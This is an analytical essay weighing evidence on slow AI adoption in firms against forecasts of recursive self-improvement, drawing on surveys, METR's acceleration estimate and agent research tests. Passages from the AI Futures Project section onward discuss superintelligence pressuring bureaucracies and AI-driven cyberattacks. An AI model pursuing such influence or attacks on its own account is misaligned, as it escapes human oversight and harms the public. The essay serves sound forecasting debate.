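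Most firms using AI have so far adopted it without reorganising their work. The US Census Bureau added detailed questions on AI to its business survey in the winter of 2025–26. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 64% of the firms using AI had changed nothing about the business in order to use it, while another 15% had built new workflows. Similarly, Kemp (2026) finds in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that employees who use AI frequently spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in how much they collaborate.

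Bonney and colleagues used the same Census data to look at how far AI had spread inside firms. They found that 18% of firms used it in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. Those firms employ 32% of workers, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found much higher adoption in *Firm Data on AI*. Working with central banks, they surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69% said their firm used AI. Adoption estimates depend heavily on the sample and the question. When the Census Bureau broadened its question from producing goods and services to any business function, its estimate rose from about 10% to 18%. The two studies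 agree much more closely on effects. About nine in ten executives reported no impact on employment or productivity over the past three years. A saving of 2% of hours would be easy for an executive to miss, especially if employees kept the time for themselves.

The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. These modest forecasts fit the idea of slow diffusion, though executives have no special insight into what AI models will be able to do in 2028.

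Surveys of firms may be a poor way to detect AI's effects on jobs. In the Census data that Tabarrok reports, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and cuts. Yet Bonney and colleagues find that employment tends to shrink at firms that build AI into their business functions and invest in it, even though very few of these firms say AI made them cut jobs. This is a correlation, and the firms might have shrunk anyway. But a manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled because the team is coping may never think of AI as the reason, and a survey would then miss the effect.

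## Whether faster AI research could get round slow diffusion

People who expect a fast takeoff can accept nearly all the evidence that ordinary workers and firms are slow to adopt AI. They think only the companies that build AI need to adopt it quickly, because those companies can use it to build something far more capable. The rest of the economy would then be dealing with that more capable system instead of a chatbot.

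The mathematician I. J. Good described this idea in 1965, as Salvaggio recalls in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

### From the laboratory outwards

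The AI Futures Project argues that AI companies adopt new models with almost no delay, because they face little regulation and are very good at using AI. The models then speed up the companies' research, and in 2025 the group expected this to become recursive self-improvement within two to ten years. Once a company has superintelligence, it could use it to overcome the remaining barriers, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

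A feedback loop of this kind does not have to produce runaway progress. Suppose the first step of progress takes a year, and each step makes researchers twice as fast. If every step needs the same amount of work, the steps take 1, ½, ¼ and so on of a year, and any number of them fits into two years. But if each step also needs twice as much work as the one before, every step takes a year and progress does not accelerate. Whether AI research speeds up faster than it gets harder is an empirical question, and the answer could change over time.

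Even explosively fast progress in AI research would not settle what happens outside the laboratory. Suppose an application of AI takes 20 years to have its full economic effect, with 2 years spent on developing methods and 18 on building products, getting people to adopt them and reorganising around them.

| Invented case | Methods | Later stages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 2 years | 18 years | 20 years |
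| Research ten times faster | 0.2 | 18 | 18.2 |
| Research ten times faster, later stages twice as fast | 0.2 | 9 | 9.2 |
| Everything ten times faster | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 |

Making research ten times faster saves 1.8 years, and making it infinitely fast would save only 2. Nearly all the possible gain lies in the 18 years, so the main disagreement between the two sides is whether better AI shortens those too. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the same two questions, and its author suspects that better capabilities will do less to overcome many of the later barriers than people assume.

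Narayanan and Kapoor again reply that these bottlenecks lie outside the AI system. Narayanan's usual example, repeated in *What will be left for us to work on?*, is the clinical trial, which often needs thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. This is convincing for the time a trial spends waiting to see whether patients stay well, but much less so for other parts of the 18 years. Connecting an AI system to a hospital's records, training the staff and redesigning the workflow are mostly intellectual work, and better AI could do a lot of it. Even in clinical trials, choosing better drug candidates would mean fewer failures. The later stages would probably shrink very unevenly, with the few that shrank least determining the total time.

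The example also leaves out the feedback loop between use and research. If research depends on users as much as Narayanan and Kapoor think, it could not become ten times faster on its own unless later systems learn from much less data, as the AI Futures Project expects.

### How many adopters it takes

The AI Futures Project says the adopters that matter, besides the AI companies, are governments and armed forces. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. The group isn't worried that some parts of government adopt technology slowly. It argues that the government archives that still resist computers matter less than the politician at the top who won office by being good at Twitter.

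The group also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance, since a White House staffer could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session. Several media outlets suspected in April 2025 that something like this had happened, but the government denied it. The objection is good where a few people make decisions for everybody, but it doesn't apply to productivity, which rises only when many people work differently. The evidence about governments and armed forces is also thin. The survey counts mundane uses as well as serious ones, and a defence contract shows that an army intends to use AI, not that it has reorganised around it.

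Cybersecurity is a better test. By 2026, AI models were good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to pose a practical problem. One group with a capable model can harm everyone who runs a flawed program, including people who have never used AI, so slow average adoption doesn't protect people from these attacks.

Defence is more complicated because, although finding flaws can speed up almost overnight, fixing them still depends on many other people. A small team can use the same kind of model to find a flaw before attackers do and write a repair that protects millions of users. But a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to check the report and the repair, and then everyone who runs the program has to install the new version. Some organisations take months to do this, and some old equipment is never updated.

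The claim that a few adopters are enough looks right for attacks and half right for defence. This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, because it means some harms can arrive well before the economic benefits. It gives less support to the prediction of a sudden economic transformation, because breaking something that millions use takes far fewer people than rebuilding it.

### Speed limits on methods

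Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI methods can improve arbitrarily fast, because researchers herd around popular ideas, but their argument doesn't depend on this doubt. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, yet the field neglected neural networks for decades and has now relied on the transformer for most of a decade despite its well-known limitations. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas are less likely to break through in fields that publish more.

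The AI Futures Project accepts that this is a possible risk but thinks it is small compared with the evident speed of AI research. Automation could make herding worse, because a thousand copies of one model might crowd into the same ideas even more than a thousand people do. It could also reduce herding, because cheap automated experiments would let a company try unfashionable ideas without asking anyone to risk a career on them.

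In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that automation would play a gradually larger part in AI research, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project expects no such moment either. The curves in its model are all smooth, but they become extremely steep. Calling the change "gradual" without giving a rate therefore doesn't distinguish the two positions.

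By July 2026, Narayanan had a more specific objection. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he wrote that "recursive self-improvement" could mean a language model suggesting thousands of small changes while a program keeps the ones that work, which he called "glorified hyperparameter search". It could also mean replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of AI researchers worldwide. He expects the near-term version to improve things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, but not to produce creativity, because nobody knows how to test for it. He also treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate kinds of progress, none of which implies any of the others.

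Narayanan acknowledged some counterexamples to his view of AI creativity in narrow domains, such as the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI systems have since settled much more famous mathematical problems. Computers can check proofs, so these results fit his distinction between checkable and uncheckable work, but he now looks too confident in saying that language models are "nowhere close" to great feats of scientific creativity.

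### How much research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the research went. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true gain could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because people spend time supervising it.

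Counts of code are a worse measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer by the second quarter of 2026, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

METR came closest to measuring the speed of research. A small team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,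 2026).

The factor of two is very uncertain. Lorica notes that it could be from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check the main grounds for it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The team saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

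Salvaggio is suspicious of the exercise because Anthropic commissioned it and was about to sell shares to the public. However, Mowshowitz says METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, draws a stronger conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration defined in its safety policy. Under that definition, capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. However, one doubling shows that AI can speed up research, but not whether the next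 doubling will take more or less time than the last one. In the invented example, doubling the pace of research saves one year out of twenty.

### Two rejected papers

Narayanan and Kapoor have been running their own tests of AI agents, under the name CRUX. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an early test in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with a single avoidable human intervention. Agents did much worse when tested on research.

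In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The agents therefore couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers, having spent months on the same questions, could judge the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, more money for experiments, and web access.

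The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. The authors then scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting a shift in a model's data, found that none worked, and concluded that it couldn't be done, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". Automated reviews of both agents' drafts raised many of the same objections as the human reviews. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

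GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model, failed in much the same way on one of the questions when run with OpenAI's own agent software. It did spend the $3,000, in just over two days.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They released the reviews and survey responses so that others could check their interpretation, and the scores were so low that some bias in the grading would hardly change the conclusion. A bigger limitation is that they could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had restricted its abilities in AI research. Several stronger models have appeared since.

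The results don't contradict METR's. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at an AI company is open-ended research rather than trying many variations and keeping whatever scores best. If most of it is trying variations, agents that can't write an acceptable paper could still double the pace. Progress would then depend on how far a company can get before it needs a new idea.

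### What would count as failure

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the *AI 2027* authors, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen. It grew out of a workshop where people from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none.

The central concept in the statement is *strong AGI*, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, and can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, with industries handing over tasks slowly as they come to trust the systems. The *AI 2027* side adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier. Both sides also agree that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade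 would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in that case their view would have failed or would no longer be useful.

This is a real concession because it describes an outcome that would refute their view, but they could still dispute whether that outcome had occurred. They regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and think building it requires feedback from the real world. If a company built a system in its laboratory that *AI 2027* would call strong AGI, Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that it wasn't AGI yet, and the two sides might argue for years about what the term means.

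Both sides wrote that before strong AGI, automating part of AI research would leave some other part as the bottleneck, so total progress would accelerate, "but not dramatically so". This claim has received less attention but may be easier to test. If METR's doubling holds up and a doubling counts as dramatic, it would be evidence against the claim.

Between publishing *AI 2027* and the joint statement, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen became less confident of a very early date for strong AGI. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. Evidence from 2026 suggests earlier dates. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration that METR found several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule, and thinks a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement. His comparison is at least as uncertain as METR's estimate.

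Narayanan and Kapoor have also shifted, though more in emphasis than in their predictions. In April 2025 they wrote that the speed of progress in methods was "not directly relevant" to AI's impacts. Later that year they conceded in a footnote that recursive self-improvement would make it more likely that they were wrong, and in July 2026 Narayanan added the proviso about a discontinuity to the framework itself. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 10 November 2026) announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). The first question on its research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and the lab plans to repeat the CRUX tests regularly with better models.

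They still expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on capabilities. But they now want early warning of the development most likely to prove them wrong, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with calling the speed of methods irrelevant. STABL will also look for ways to remove bottlenecks, such as whether regulators could accept more drug testing by computer simulation. If that works, people could cut some of the 18 years in the invented example by changing the rules, without superintelligence.
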